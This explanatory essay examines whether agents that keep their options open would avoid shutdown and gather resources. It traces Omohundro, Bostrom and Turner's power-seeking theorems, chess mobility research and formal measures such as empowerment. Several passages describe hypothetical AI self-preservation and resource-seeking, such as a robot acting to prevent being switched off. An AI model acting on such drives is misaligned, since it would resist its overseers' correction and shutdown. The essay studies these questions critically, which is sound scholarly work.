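# Would an artificial agent that keeps its options open avoid death and seek resources?

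## What is the argument?

An artificial agent is a program or robot that chooses actions according to a goal or a scoring rule. Examples include a chess program, a robot that finds its own way through a building, and a language model that works through a long task on a computer. Since the late 2000s, several researchers have argued that sufficiently capable agents would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, even if nobody had programmed them to do either.

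One argument that an agent would avoid death and seek resources starts from its options, meaning the futures it can bring about from its current situation. An agent that keeps as many options as it can will avoid situations that leave it few. It will therefore protect itself, because being dead or switched off leaves it no options, and accumulate money and power, because they give it many.

Two comparisons make this plausible. The first is with chess, where a player's mobility is the number of legal moves available. High mobility is usually a good sign, even before the player knows which moves will matter, and a checkmated player has no legal moves. The second is with saving. Someone who hasn't decided whether to go back to university or open a shop still has reason to save, since money would help with either. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) make both comparisons in *Keep Your Options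 Open*, writing that mobility is a powerful guide to play in a number of strategy games and that "to a person more money means more opportunities and more options". The cases differ in that the rules of chess define every legal move, while no set of rules defines everything a person can do with money.

### The steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. The agent prefers situations that leave it more options.
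2. Death or shutdown leaves the agent no options.
3. So, other things being equal, the agent avoids death and shutdown. (This depends on 1 and 2.)
4. Money, tools and influence give the agent more options.
5. So, other things being equal, the agent gathers money, tools and influence. (This depends on 1 and 4.)

"Prefers" means only that the agent's program ranks such situations higher. It implies nothing about feelings or a fear of death.

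Premise 2 is the safest of the three. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that a destroyed agent has only one strategy left, which is to do nothing. An agent that survives could also do nothing and, with some idealisation, get the same result. Survival therefore keeps available the one future that death would have brought, and normally adds others.

Premise 4 is a claim about the world, and it can fail where premise 2 holds. For example, a program whose whole world is a chessboard has no use for money, because there is nothing to buy. A reader could therefore accept that an agent would avoid shutdown but doubt that it would try to get rich. Both conclusions need premise 1, which an agent might satisfy for two very different reasons.

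### The direct version and the derived version

In the direct version, a programmer builds an option-maximising agent, which scores each situation by how many options it leaves the agent. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) describe simulated agents of this kind in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. The agents' only objective is to keep taking varied actions and reaching varied situations for as long as possible. Food matters to them because moving uses energy, and survival matters because a dead agent cannot move. A situation in which an agent can only stay put for ever scores zero, so the design "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct", as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put it. Premise 1 is true of such an agent by construction, provided the score really measures options.

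In the derived version, the agent has some other goal, such as winning at chess or curing a disease, and keeps its options open because that helps. This version needs an argument for premise 1, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, with theorems about the best course of action for most goals an agent might have. Informally, they contrast "live and keep some options open" with "die and keep no options open".

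Keeping options open is an instrumental goal in the strict sense only in the derived version. Turner and colleagues call an action instrumental to an objective when it helps to achieve that objective. An agent designed to maximise its options keeps them open for no further purpose. Survival and food are instrumental for this agent, but they serve one unusual goal that its designer chose. An instrumental goal is convergent when it helps with most goals, and an agent with a single objective cannot show that survival and food meet that condition.

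Evidence for one version is therefore not always evidence for the other. If a simulated robot built to maximise its options walks around a pit, we learn something about that objective but little about a robot built to play chess. The versions also call for different remedies. A designer who dislikes how an option-maximising agent behaves can give it another objective. If the derived version is right, that may not help, because most other objectives would produce the same behaviour.

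### A room with two exits and a pit

Researchers usually state both versions using a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves step by step between situations. The next situation depends only on the current one and the action the agent takes.

In a simple example, a robot starts in a room with a pit that nothing can get out of. The left exit leads to a closet with two spots to stand on, and the right exit leads to a corridor that ends in a hall with four corners. Doors lock behind the robot, and it cannot wait in the room or the corridor. Once in the closet or the hall, it can stay where it is or move to any other spot or corner there at each step.

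A state is a complete description of the agent's situation in the model. This model has nine: the room, two spots in the closet, the corridor, four corners of the hall, and the pit. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, for instance "leave by the right exit, go on to the hall, then stay in the first corner". The pit is a terminal state, a state the agent can never leave, which is how models represent death or shutdown. Nothing else marks the pit as death, so a locked cell with a single spot to stand on would be represented the same way.

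In the direct version, the robot's program counts the different paths open to it over the next few steps and steers toward the place with the highest count. The number of steps it looks ahead is called its horizon.

| Horizon | Paths from the closet | Paths from the corridor | Paths from the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 steps | 8 | 16 | 1 |

With a horizon of one step, the robot's program scores the corridor no higher than the pit and the robot goes left, but with a horizon of three steps it goes right. The horizon also matters for more refined measures, such as empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that an agent maximising empowerment over a short time will generally act differently from one maximising it over a long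 time. So even an agent whose explicit objective is to keep its options open may fail to recognise a narrow passage to a better place.

For the derived version, remove the path-counting and give the robot a reward function, which assigns to each state a number that says how much the robot is paid for being there. Let the first spot in the closet pay 4 at every step and the first corner of the hall pay 6, with nothing anywhere else. The closet is one step away and the hall is two. A discount rate, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, settles how much the delay matters: the robot multiplies a payment that is *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. Adding up all future payments gives

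- closet: 4γ / (1 − γ)
- hall: 6γ² / (1 − γ)

The hall is worth more than the closet whenever γ is above two thirds. At γ = 0.9, the total is 36 for the closet and 48.6 for the hall. At γ = 0.5, the total is 4 for the closet and 3 for the hall, so the robot goes left to the closet. The robot doesn't count its options in either case, and it avoids the pit because the pit gives no reward.

It is easy to write a reward function that reverses this. If only the pit gives reward, the best policy is to jump in. The derived version is therefore a claim about most goals, not all of them. The robot can settle in seven places: four in the hall, two in the closet and one in the pit. If each is equally likely to give the most reward, and γ is close enough to 1 that delay hardly matters, the best policy leads to the hall with probability 4/7, to the closet with probability 2/7 and to the pit with probability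 1/7. The theorems generalise this kind of count.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of extending this argument from chess to other activities is older than most of the field. The British psychiatrist Eliot Slater spoke at a London symposium on information theory about how a computer might judge a chess position. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, Slater (1950) proposed that, tactics aside, the machine could try to maximise the difference between its own mobility and its opponent's. He ended the paper by speculating that many other games, "from draughts to war", come down to the same thing. His proposal doesn't fit neatly into either version of the argument. The machine would be programmed to maximise a mobility score, as in the direct version, but Slater chose that score because it seemed likely to win games. The score also rewards taking moves away from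 the opponent as much as gaining moves oneself, which a simple count of one's own options does not.

The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster made this idea a rule of conduct: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites his rule as one of the ideas behind empowerment, and so behind the direct version.

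The derived version developed separately, and at first it reasoned directly from an agent's goal to its survival, without explicitly mentioning options. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot "plays no more games of chess" once it is switched off, so if it values playing chess, it will rank being switched off very low and act to prevent it. A similar argument applies to resources, because they help with almost any goal.

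Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea in the form that most later writers quote. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make the agent's goal more likely to be realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this claim about what would be useful, Bostrom predicts that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. Bostrom discusses five of them: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom does not list keeping options open separately. Bostrom also thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return but no drive to do it.

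The section "Maximizing Future Choice" in the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015; first versions 2014) comes closest to the whole argument. Hibbard starts from a program he had written in 1980 for the board game Othello, which played much better once it took mobility into account. He then argues that an agent that maximises any utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) will act to increase its own future options and reduce those of its competitors, because both help it to score higher. This is premise 1 in its derived form. Premise 2 is missing, because the mathematical framework he uses at that point assumes that the agent will go on acting, "with no possibility that the agent may die or be incapacitated". The formal model that combines options and death comes from Turner and colleagues.

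### What the argument turns on

Much depends on what counts as an option. The robot in the example counted paths, and over two steps the closet and the corridor each had four. If it had counted the places where it could end up, the corridor would have had four and the closet two. Neither count is obviously the right one. Outside the model, someone also has to decide when two courses of events are different enough to count separately. If every sequence of moves counts, for example, a robot that can only move between two spots in a closet still has an astronomical number of possible paths over a year.

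Premise 1 gives the direction of an agent's preference but not its strength, so the conclusions don't establish what an agent would sacrifice for another option. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue them, and that they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent with several goals may value options and still give them up for something it values more. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the derived version, adds that most real choices close off some possibilities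 and open others. In such cases, we may not be able to tell which alternative leaves the agent with more power until we know its goals.

Finally, it is unclear how much of the argument carries over from games to the world. A chess player cannot acquire extra moves, and everyone who knows the rules will count the same number of legal moves. Outside games, gathering resources takes time and provokes other people, so trying to gain options can eliminate some. The comparison between checkmate and shutdown is also loose, because checkmate ends the game for good, whereas people can restart a program they have switched off. Bostrom points out that software agents can make exact copies of themselves, in which case the survival of any one copy may matter little to achieving the agent's goal.

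## Does having more moves help a player win?

Winning players may have more moves only because they are winning. If so, a chess player might gain nothing by trying to have more legal moves. Chess supports the argument about options only if aiming for more moves helps a player win.

If having more moves helps a player win at chess, then keeping options open is a good means to at least one goal, which is a small piece of evidence for the derived version. How well a computer plays when someone programs it to maximise mobility is a question about the direct version.

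### Slater's master games

Slater based his 1950 proposal for a chess computer on games between masters. The sample in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* comes from five tournaments (St Petersburg 1914, New York 1916, London 1922, Hastings 1922 and Kecskemét 1927) and two matches, Capablanca against Alekhine and Alekhine against Euwe. To value each kind of position, Slater subtracted Black's wins from White's in the games that followed from it, then divided by the number of games. A value of +1 means that White always won, and −1 means that Black always did.

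By this measure, an extra pawn at move 20 was worth +0.27 when White had it and −0.21 when Black did. But one player led in material by move 20 in only 98 of 350 games, so a machine that counted only pieces would have had little to guide it through the opening.

Slater then charted the number of legal moves through 78 games that one side had won by move 40. Both players' counts rose as they brought out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. The eventual winners had more moves than the losers, and their lead grew. Part of that is unsurprising, since a player about to be checkmated usually has few pieces left and few squares for the king.

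Games in which material was still level at move 20 make a better test. For these Slater calculated M, the difference between White's and Black's legal moves as a share of the total. (The printed formula omits the division, but Slater gives M limits of −1 and +1, which a plain difference would not have.) The results lay close to a straight line:

value = 0.086 + 1.658 × M

If White has 33 legal moves and Black has 27, M is 0.1 and the value is about +0.25, nearly as much as White got from an extra pawn. The number of games behind this line is uncertain, because Slater gives it as 380 but mentions only 350 games in total a few paragraphs earlier.

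A clear trend across hundreds of games can still be a poor guide to the result of any one game. Slater reports that random guesses at the results scored 89 error points per hundred games. Wins, draws and losses were about equally common, so random guesses would be wrong only about 67 times in a hundred. The total of 89 makes sense if mistaking a win for a loss, or the reverse, counted as two points and any other mistake as one. Ranking the games by M at move 20 reduced the total to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. Slater called this efficiency "rather low". He also pointed out that players often fail to win positions they should have won. Judging by Alekhine's notes on tournament games, such lapses alone came to 40 points per hundred, so even a perfect judge of positions would have predicted many results wrongly.

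In 1987, Dap Hartmann found the same correlation in grandmaster games. Players with more choices per move won a larger proportion of their games.

### Turing's laundry

*Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, by MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing, records the objections that Slater's listeners raised at the London symposium. Alan Turing, who was not a scheduled speaker (Hodges, *Turing Sources*), made the most damaging one. He accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better in normal play, but denied that a player should therefore try to maximise it. Someone who studied the laundry of men in various positions, he said, might conclude that the way to get ahead in life was to send a large number of shirts to the wash every week.

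The objection depends largely on the words "normal play". The masters in Slater's sample were trying to win, and mobility came along with good positions. A machine that sought mobility for its own sake might reach positions with many legal moves and no other merit, and Slater's sample would have included few, if any, of these. Turing added that nobody could foresee mobility many moves ahead, so in practice a machine would be maximising it over the next move or two.

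Slater replied that Turing had cause and effect the wrong way round. He said that an advantage in mobility usually appears several moves before anyone can detect a strategic advantage by other means. But this timing doesn't show that mobility causes the strategic advantage, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Slater also argued that mobility decides the game by definition, because checkmate reduces the loser's legal moves to zero. This is true of the last move, but it doesn't establish that five extra legal moves at move 20 are worth having.

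The statistician I. J. Good thought that mobility might be enough for judging quiet positions but not for tactics. He thought a machine should follow every forcing line, such as a series of captures, until the position became quiet, and only then apply a measure like mobility. The number of such lines varies so much that analysing one position might take a tenth of a second or a hundred years, so Good wanted the machine to track the time and examine fewer lines when time was short. Slater agreed about tactics and said he had never meant to dismiss them.

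F. L. Stumpers, who had discussed chess machines with the former world champion Max Euwe, thought that too much stress on mobility would take chess back to the classical school of Siegbert Tarrasch. In the 1920s Réti, Euwe and Alekhine had shown that mobility and space also bring "a great responsibility", presumably because a player who has taken space must then defend it. Alekhine even played an opening in which Black's knight moves around the board without gaining Black any mobility. Slater replied that chess has fashions and that this one was not necessarily final. Stumpers conceded that mobility mattered once a player had taken many other things into account.

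Later programmers agreed with Slater that mobility was worth scoring and with Turing that it should not be maximised. *Mobility*, an undated article on the Chessprogramming wiki, an online encyclopedia of computer chess, reports that two entrants in the 1974 world computer championship, Freedom and Papa, used it as the main term in their scoring. The article also reports that most strong programs score mobility in some way, usually as one term among several. Few use Slater's simple count. Many give a bishop's moves more weight than a rook's in the opening, for example, and some count only squares where the opponent cannot profitably capture the piece. OliThink comes closest to Slater's design, scoring only material and mobility. Good's method of searching the forcing lines and then scoring the quiet positions also became standard.

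The strongest recent programs have moved away from hand-written rules of this kind. In 2024 the developers of Stockfish, for years one of the best chess programs, removed the last of its hand-written scoring, so that it relies entirely on a neural network trained on many positions to score them. Stockfish therefore has no explicit mobility term. Its network may have learned something equivalent, but only studying its internal workings could establish that.

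### Playing chess with random scores

The success of programs that score mobility doesn't fully answer Turing, because those programs also use many other kinds of chess knowledge. Beal and Smith (1994) came closer with an experiment in which a program's play improved even though it had almost no knowledge of chess.

An ordinary chess program uses a procedure called minimax. It looks a certain number of plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), scores the positions at the end of its search, and works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest. Beal and Smith kept this procedure but replaced the scores with random numbers. The program played at random when it looked one ply ahead, but it played much better when it looked further.

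One possible explanation is that a deeper search finds more checkmates. To rule this out, Beal and Smith compared the program with another that searched to the same depth and recognised the same checkmates, but scored every unfinished position as zero and broke ties at random. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes these controls and reports that a five-ply search won all 100 games against a random player, but doesn't make clear whether that search used random scores or zeros.

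The random scores work because of how minimax treats long lists of numbers. Suppose that every score is a random number between 0 and 1. The more numbers there are to choose from, the higher the highest is likely to be, and the lower the lowest:

| How many random scores | Highest, on average | Lowest, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

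When the program searches one ply deep, each of its moves leads to one position with one random score, so every move is equally likely to have the best score.

At two plies, the program scores the opponent's replies. If move A leaves the opponent two replies and move B leaves eight, the program gives each of the ten replies a random score and assumes that the opponent will pick the lowest one available. The lowest of all ten is equally likely to belong to any reply, so 80% of the time it belongs to a reply to B and the program plays A, purely because A gives the opponent less choice. Such a program will often give check, since a player in check usually has few legal replies.

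At three plies, the program's own next moves count as well. Suppose A and B each leave the opponent one reply, after which the program will have eight moves if it played A and two if it played B. The program chooses the move that leads to the highest of the ten scores, so it again plays A 80% of the time. It tends to increase its own mobility and reduce its opponent's, roughly as Slater proposed, without ever counting legal moves. With each further ply, the search takes account of mobility one turn later, so a deeper search favours moves that keep the advantage for longer.

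Scoring final positions at random is not quite the same as counting paths, which is how the robot compared the closet with the hall. Suppose that move A allows the opponent two replies, each followed by three moves for the program, and move B allows three replies, each followed by two. Both lead to six final positions, so a path count would rate them equal. Random scores favour A about 75% of the time, because A gives the program more choice and its opponent less.

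Extra mobility often comes with extra pieces, but another of Beal and Smith's experiments suggests that the program benefited from more than keeping its pieces on the board. Two programs counted material in the same way, but one added a random number worth less than a pawn. Searching five plies ahead, the program with the random number scored 63% against the other. It scored 97% when both programs also followed captures to the end before counting material. Since both programs already valued pieces, the advantage must have come largely from something else, probably mobility.

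That is a fairly good reply to Turing. A program that favored mobility, and had little other information to guide it, won games it would otherwise have lost. The result also bears on the derived version of the argument, because nobody had programmed it to favor mobility. Each set of random scores works like an arbitrary goal, and for most such goals the best plan includes positions where the program has more moves. The resemblance is limited, because the program draws new scores at every turn, so it never pursues one goal for long, and because it plans against an opponent whose aims are exactly opposed to its own.

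### What Levene and Fenner proved

Mark Levene and Trevor Fenner set out to explain the experiment mathematically. In *A partial analysis of minimaxing game trees with random leaf values* (1995), they showed that a two-ply random search plays chess better than a one-ply search, provided that moves are better the more they restrict the opponent's choice. Their later paper, *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (2001), covers searches of any depth.

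The central idea of the later paper is domination. One move dominates another if, at every later turn within the search, it gives the opponent at most as many choices as the other move would, and the program at least as many. Domination is strict if at least one of these numbers differs between the two moves. Levene and Fenner proved that random search is more likely to choose a strictly dominating move than the move it dominates. If every position had the same number of legal moves, random search would have no preference, so the effect comes entirely from differences in mobility.

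To simplify the mathematics, Levene and Fenner assumed that all positions at the same depth after a given move offer the same number of choices. Real chess is less regular, and many pairs of moves involve a trade-off between giving the program more choice and giving the opponent less. In one of their examples, the first move leaves the opponent two replies, each followed by three moves for the program, and the second leaves one reply followed by two moves. Random search slightly favours the first move if there are only two possible scores, but favours the second if there are three or more. They left open how to measure mobility in such cases.

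Domination also doesn't guarantee that a deeper search plays better, since a move that dominates over three plies may not dominate over five. Showing that a deeper search wins more often required assuming that every move is either good or bad, and that beyond the depth of the shallower search, good moves give the program much more choice and bad moves give the opponent much more. Under these assumptions, a program that looks at least two plies further ahead will win more than half of the decisive games, as long as the random scores have a wide enough range. Whether one extra ply is enough is an open question.

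Levene and Fenner proved that random search favors mobility, but this doesn't prove that mobility wins games. They call the link between mobility and good moves the "mobility assumption", and a game could easily violate it. Beal and Smith found that random search wins at chess. We need both results to conclude that mobility is worth seeking in chess.

### Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on a board and turn over any opposing discs that they trap in a line. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. A player must turn over at least one disc with every move, so someone who takes many discs early often has few legal moves later. This makes Othello a good test of whether mobility itself matters, since in chess the player with more pieces tends to have more moves too.

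The improvement in Hibbard's 1980 program came from one feature, the number of moves available to it minus the number available to its opponent. Hibbard, like Slater, put this measure in by hand. Other researchers later trained neural networks to play Othello, and the networks learned to use mobility during training. *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* reports that the best of these networks, looking only one ply ahead, won 70% of its games against a program that looked three plies ahead but ignored mobility.

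The networks are better evidence for the derived version than Hibbard's program is. Hibbard built a preference for mobility into his program, whereas the networks came to favour mobility because it helped them play well, which is how an instrumental goal should arise. However, they are evidence about only one goal, winning at Othello.

### Positions where fewer moves are better

In chess, having one legal move can be worse than having none. Suppose Black, to move, has a king on e8, and White has a pawn on e7 and a king on d6. Black's only legal move is king to f7. White then moves the king to d7, promotes the pawn to a queen and wins. If White's king is on e6 instead, Black has no legal moves and the game is a draw.

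The position with the white king on d6 is an example of zugzwang, in which a player would be safe if he could pass. The extra option of doing nothing would save Black's game, so zugzwang is not a counterexample to the value of having options. But it shows that counting legal moves can be misleading when every move is bad and the player cannot wait. Outside chess, an agent can usually wait, which avoids this problem.

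With the white king on e6 and Black to move, Black is in stalemate because he has no legal move and his king is not under attack. Stalemate is harder to reconcile with Slater's remark about checkmate. In both cases the player to move has no legal moves, and only a rule makes checkmate a loss and stalemate a draw. Players have long disputed that rule. Haworth, a researcher on computer chess, recounts that the world champion Emanuel Lasker wanted to award 0.8 of a point for stalemating an opponent, while the grandmaster Nigel Short argued for a full point.

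The two versions of the argument lead to different predictions in chess. An option-maximising program that counts only its own moves would treat stalemate as no better than checkmate, because both leave it with no moves. It would avoid both, even when stalemate was its only escape from a lost position. A program that tries to get the best result would head for stalemate in that position. A state with no options is bad for an agent with a goal only if the goal makes it bad, and in chess the goal sometimes doesn't.

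Sacrifices are a milder exception. In one well-known pattern, White moves the queen, its most mobile piece, next to the black king in the corner, where a rook has to capture it. A white knight then gives checkmate, because Black's own pieces block all the king's escape squares. A program that counted its own moves one turn ahead would reject the sacrifice. One that looked three plies ahead and subtracted the opponent's moves from its own might well find it, since the sacrifice leaves Black with one legal reply and then none. So some apparent exceptions to the value of mobility come from not looking far enough ahead, which was part of Turing's complaint.

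### Why a chess program does not protect itself

A chess program that favors positions with more available moves does nothing to avoid being unplugged, because its search covers only arrangements of pieces and the legal moves between them. No arrangement represents the computer losing power, and no legal move could prevent it. The program's model does include terminal states, but these are checkmate, stalemate and other draws, which end only the game.

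Making a chess program stronger does not make it try to preserve itself. A deeper search examines more chess positions, and a heavier weight on mobility changes which of them the program chooses. The best chess programs have played far better than any human for many years without acting to keep themselves running. To resist being switched off, Omohundro's chess robot needs a model of the world that includes itself and its switch, and these programs have no such model.

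Hibbard makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Writing in the mid-2010s, he said that engineers had designed most of the Google car's model of roads, kerbs, traffic signals, cyclists and pedestrians, and that this model "cannot express any action to manipulate or threaten humanity". He expected later systems to learn their own models of the world, which would be too complex for their designers to understand or to fit with detailed safeguards.

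When engineers train a program by trial and error, it may still gain resources that its model does not represent. If they keep whichever versions win most often, they may favour one that happens to take memory from other programs on the same computer. But that version would have gained the memory by accident, and it could not work out in advance that someone was about to switch it off.

Hibbard also imagines a chess machine that is about to lose to a better one and avoids defeat by physically smashing its opponent. To plan that, the machine would need a model in which its opponent is a physical object as well as a source of moves. It could not get such a model by counting legal moves on a chessboard, however far ahead it looked.

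## How can an agent's options be measured?

A robot in a building has no rulebook that lists its legal moves, so anyone who programs it to keep its options open must first choose a formula for measuring how many options it has. This choice matters most for the direct version of the argument, because an option-maximising agent will seek whatever its formula scores highly, even if the programmer meant something else by options. An agent of the derived kind doesn't need such a formula, but a researcher who wants to predict what most goals would lead agents to do must also count options, and meets some of the same problems.

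Three simple states show how the formulas differ. In each, the agent has four actions: it can try to go north, south, east or west.

- In the free state, each action takes the agent to a different one of four places.
- In the dead state, all four actions leave everything as it was.
- In the noisy state, every action takes the agent to one of the four places at random, with equal chances.

If an option is a future that the agent can bring about, the agent has four options for the next step in the free state. It has one in the dead state, where it can only stay dead, and one in the noisy state, where its actions don't change the probabilities of what happens next.

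### Counting actions and places

The simplest measure is mobility, the number of actions available. All three states have a mobility of four. Mobility is a more reliable measure in chess, because every legal move changes the position. A robot that has fallen on its back can still send commands to its wheels, so counting commands would not show that it had fallen.

A second measure counts the distinct states that the agent might reach within a given number of steps. For a single step, it correctly ranks the free state, which scores four, above the dead state, which scores one. But the noisy state also scores four, although the agent has no control over where it goes. Counting only the states that the agent can reach with certainty would fix this but create another problem. An agent whose actions work 99% of the time can't reach any state with certainty, so it would score no better than an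 agent with no control.

### Empowerment

Empowerment accounts for an agent's partial control over outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues present it as a generalised form of mobility, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) set out the mathematics in detail in *Empowerment*.

Suppose the agent's only way to send a message to its later self is to choose an action now and observe the result later. In the free state it can send any of four messages, which is 2 bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. In the dead state it cannot send a message, because the result is always the same. In the noisy state the results vary, but they do not depend on which action the agent chose, so it cannot send a message there either.

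The formula uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. An outcome with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If A is the agent's action and S is what it later observes, then

empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A)

The first term is the uncertainty about the observation before we know the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. This gives 2 − 0 in the free state, 0 − 0 in the dead state and 2 − 2 in the noisy state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, so the score depends on what the agent could do, not what it usually does. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a communication channel.

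Suppose that each action in the free state works nine times in ten and otherwise leads to one of the other three places at random. Empowerment then falls from 2 bits to about 1.37, the equivalent of 2.6 fully reliable actions. By this measure, a 10% failure rate reduces the agent's options by more than a third.

To look further ahead, researchers usually treat each sequence of *n* actions as a single action and consider only what the agent observes at the end. If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could end up with. In a maze of 100 squares, Salge and colleagues report scores between 3.46 and 5.52 bits for sequences of five moves. The agent can therefore reach 11 squares from the lowest-scoring square and 46 from the highest-scoring one.

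Because the formula depends on observations, two agents with the same physical abilities can have different scores. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a grid with a box it can push. If the agent can see the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, because there it can change the box's position as well as its own. If it can't see the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere, although its pushes have the same effects. An agent's score also depends on whether it knows its starting point. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* points out that an agent on an endless grid has no empowerment if it doesn't know where it is, because it can't predict what it will observe after any of its moves.

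A person who writes a will affects what happens after they die, but empowerment doesn't count such effects because a dead agent observes nothing. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore avoid the noisy state as strongly as death, even if it would survive the noise unharmed.

### The entropy of future paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, took their measure from physics. To calculate the causal path entropy of a state, they consider every path that the system could follow from it over a fixed time τ (tau), and the probability of each path:

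S = −k × the sum over all paths of p × ln p

Here p is the probability of a path, and k is a constant that sets the units. (The published formula has an integral in place of the sum, because paths through continuous space are too numerous to list.) The entropy is high when the system could follow many paths and none is much more likely than the others. Wissner-Gross and Freer then define a force

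F = T × ∇S

where ∇S is the direction in which path entropy rises fastest and T, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the push. A simulated object under this force moves towards positions from which its future is more varied.

The formula does not distinguish between paths that an agent chooses and paths that random disturbances cause. If the agent picks its actions at random, the free state and the noisy state both have 2 bits of path entropy per step. If nothing is random, including the agent's choices, each state has only one path from it and the entropy is zero everywhere. Wissner-Gross and Freer list this as one of three cases in which the force vanishes, along with a time horizon of zero and a system that behaves the same way wherever it is.

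The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues keeps choice and chance apart. The value of a state is the expected total, over all future steps *t*, of

γ to the power *t* × [α × H(action) + β × H(next state, given the action)]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The programmer chooses the weights α and β, and the discount rate γ makes variety further in the future count for less. In most of the experiments β is zero, so only the variety of actions counts.

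| Measure, for one step | Free | Dead | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions available | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Places the agent might reach | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Path entropy, if the agent acts at random | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Maximum occupancy, α = 1 and β = 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Maximum occupancy, α = 1 and β = 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |

Under maximum occupancy, a dead agent would still score well if it could choose among actions that had no effect. With four such actions, choosing at random would earn it 2 bits at every step forever. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prevent this by allowing a dead agent only one action, "stay", so its choices have no entropy. This is a sensible way to represent death, but it means that the agent's survival instinct comes partly from the modeller's description of death, not only from the formula. *Belief-Based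 Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) keeps the assumption, describing terminal states as ones "from where no more path entropy can be generated".

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, thinks the assumption gets the physics backwards. A living body keeps itself in a narrow range of conditions, and when it dies it decays into a state of higher entropy. On this view, an agent that really maximised entropy should be drawn to death, unless its model already separates the agent from its surroundings. The objection is strongest when β is above zero, because the disorder of a decaying body could then add to the score. Decay adds nothing when β is zero, but someone still has to specify which actions belong to the agent and that it loses them when it dies. This is the separation Kiefer has in mind.

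Kiefer also notes that a negative β brings maximum occupancy close to empowerment, because the agent then prefers varied actions with predictable results. With β at −1, the noisy state falls to zero and the free state keeps its 2 bits. But the dead state also keeps its 2 bits, because actions there have no effect and their results are therefore fully predictable. Only empowerment gives the intended value in all three states without treating death as a special case.

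### Kappen's objection

In *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, Kappen (2013) argued that the force defined by Wissner-Gross and Freer is zero in the very systems they studied. Suppose a coin toss pushes a ball one step to the left or right every second. Over ten seconds, the ball could follow any of 1,024 equally likely paths, so its path entropy is 10 bits. A slope or a magnet would change where the paths lead, but there would still be 1,024 of them wherever the ball started. The path entropy is therefore the same everywhere, so no direction increases it and the force is zero.

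The general proof works the same way. When time passes in discrete steps and the next state depends only on the current one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. With the usual bell-shaped noise, the entropy of each step depends only on the size of the noise. If the noise is the same in every state, each step adds the same amount of entropy, so the path's total entropy is the same wherever it starts.

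Kappen allows for some exceptions, such as walls that absorb the ball, because a ball that starts near one loses some of its paths. But according to Kappen, objects in the simulations bounce off the walls, which reflects their paths and leaves the entropy unchanged. Variables that the calculation leaves out could also make the entropy differ from state to state. Kappen grants that this might explain the two more elaborate simulations, but not the two simpler ones, in which a particle moves to the middle of a box and a cart balances a pole. Treating time as continuous doesn't solve the problem either. The entropy grows without limit as the time steps get shorter, and its natural replacement compares the system with a reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify.

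Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply, but they could base one on their derivation, which gives zero probability to any path that leaves the allowed region. If the simulations discarded such paths, the walls would be absorbing and the force could be real. Kappen answers that the walls would then cause all of the behaviour.

Another way to avoid Kappen's result is to change the path probabilities. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the causal entropic principle as giving every available path the same probability. Path entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, which can differ from place to place, so Kappen's calculation no longer applies. But this measure differs from the one in the 2013 formula, which takes its probabilities from how the system actually moves.

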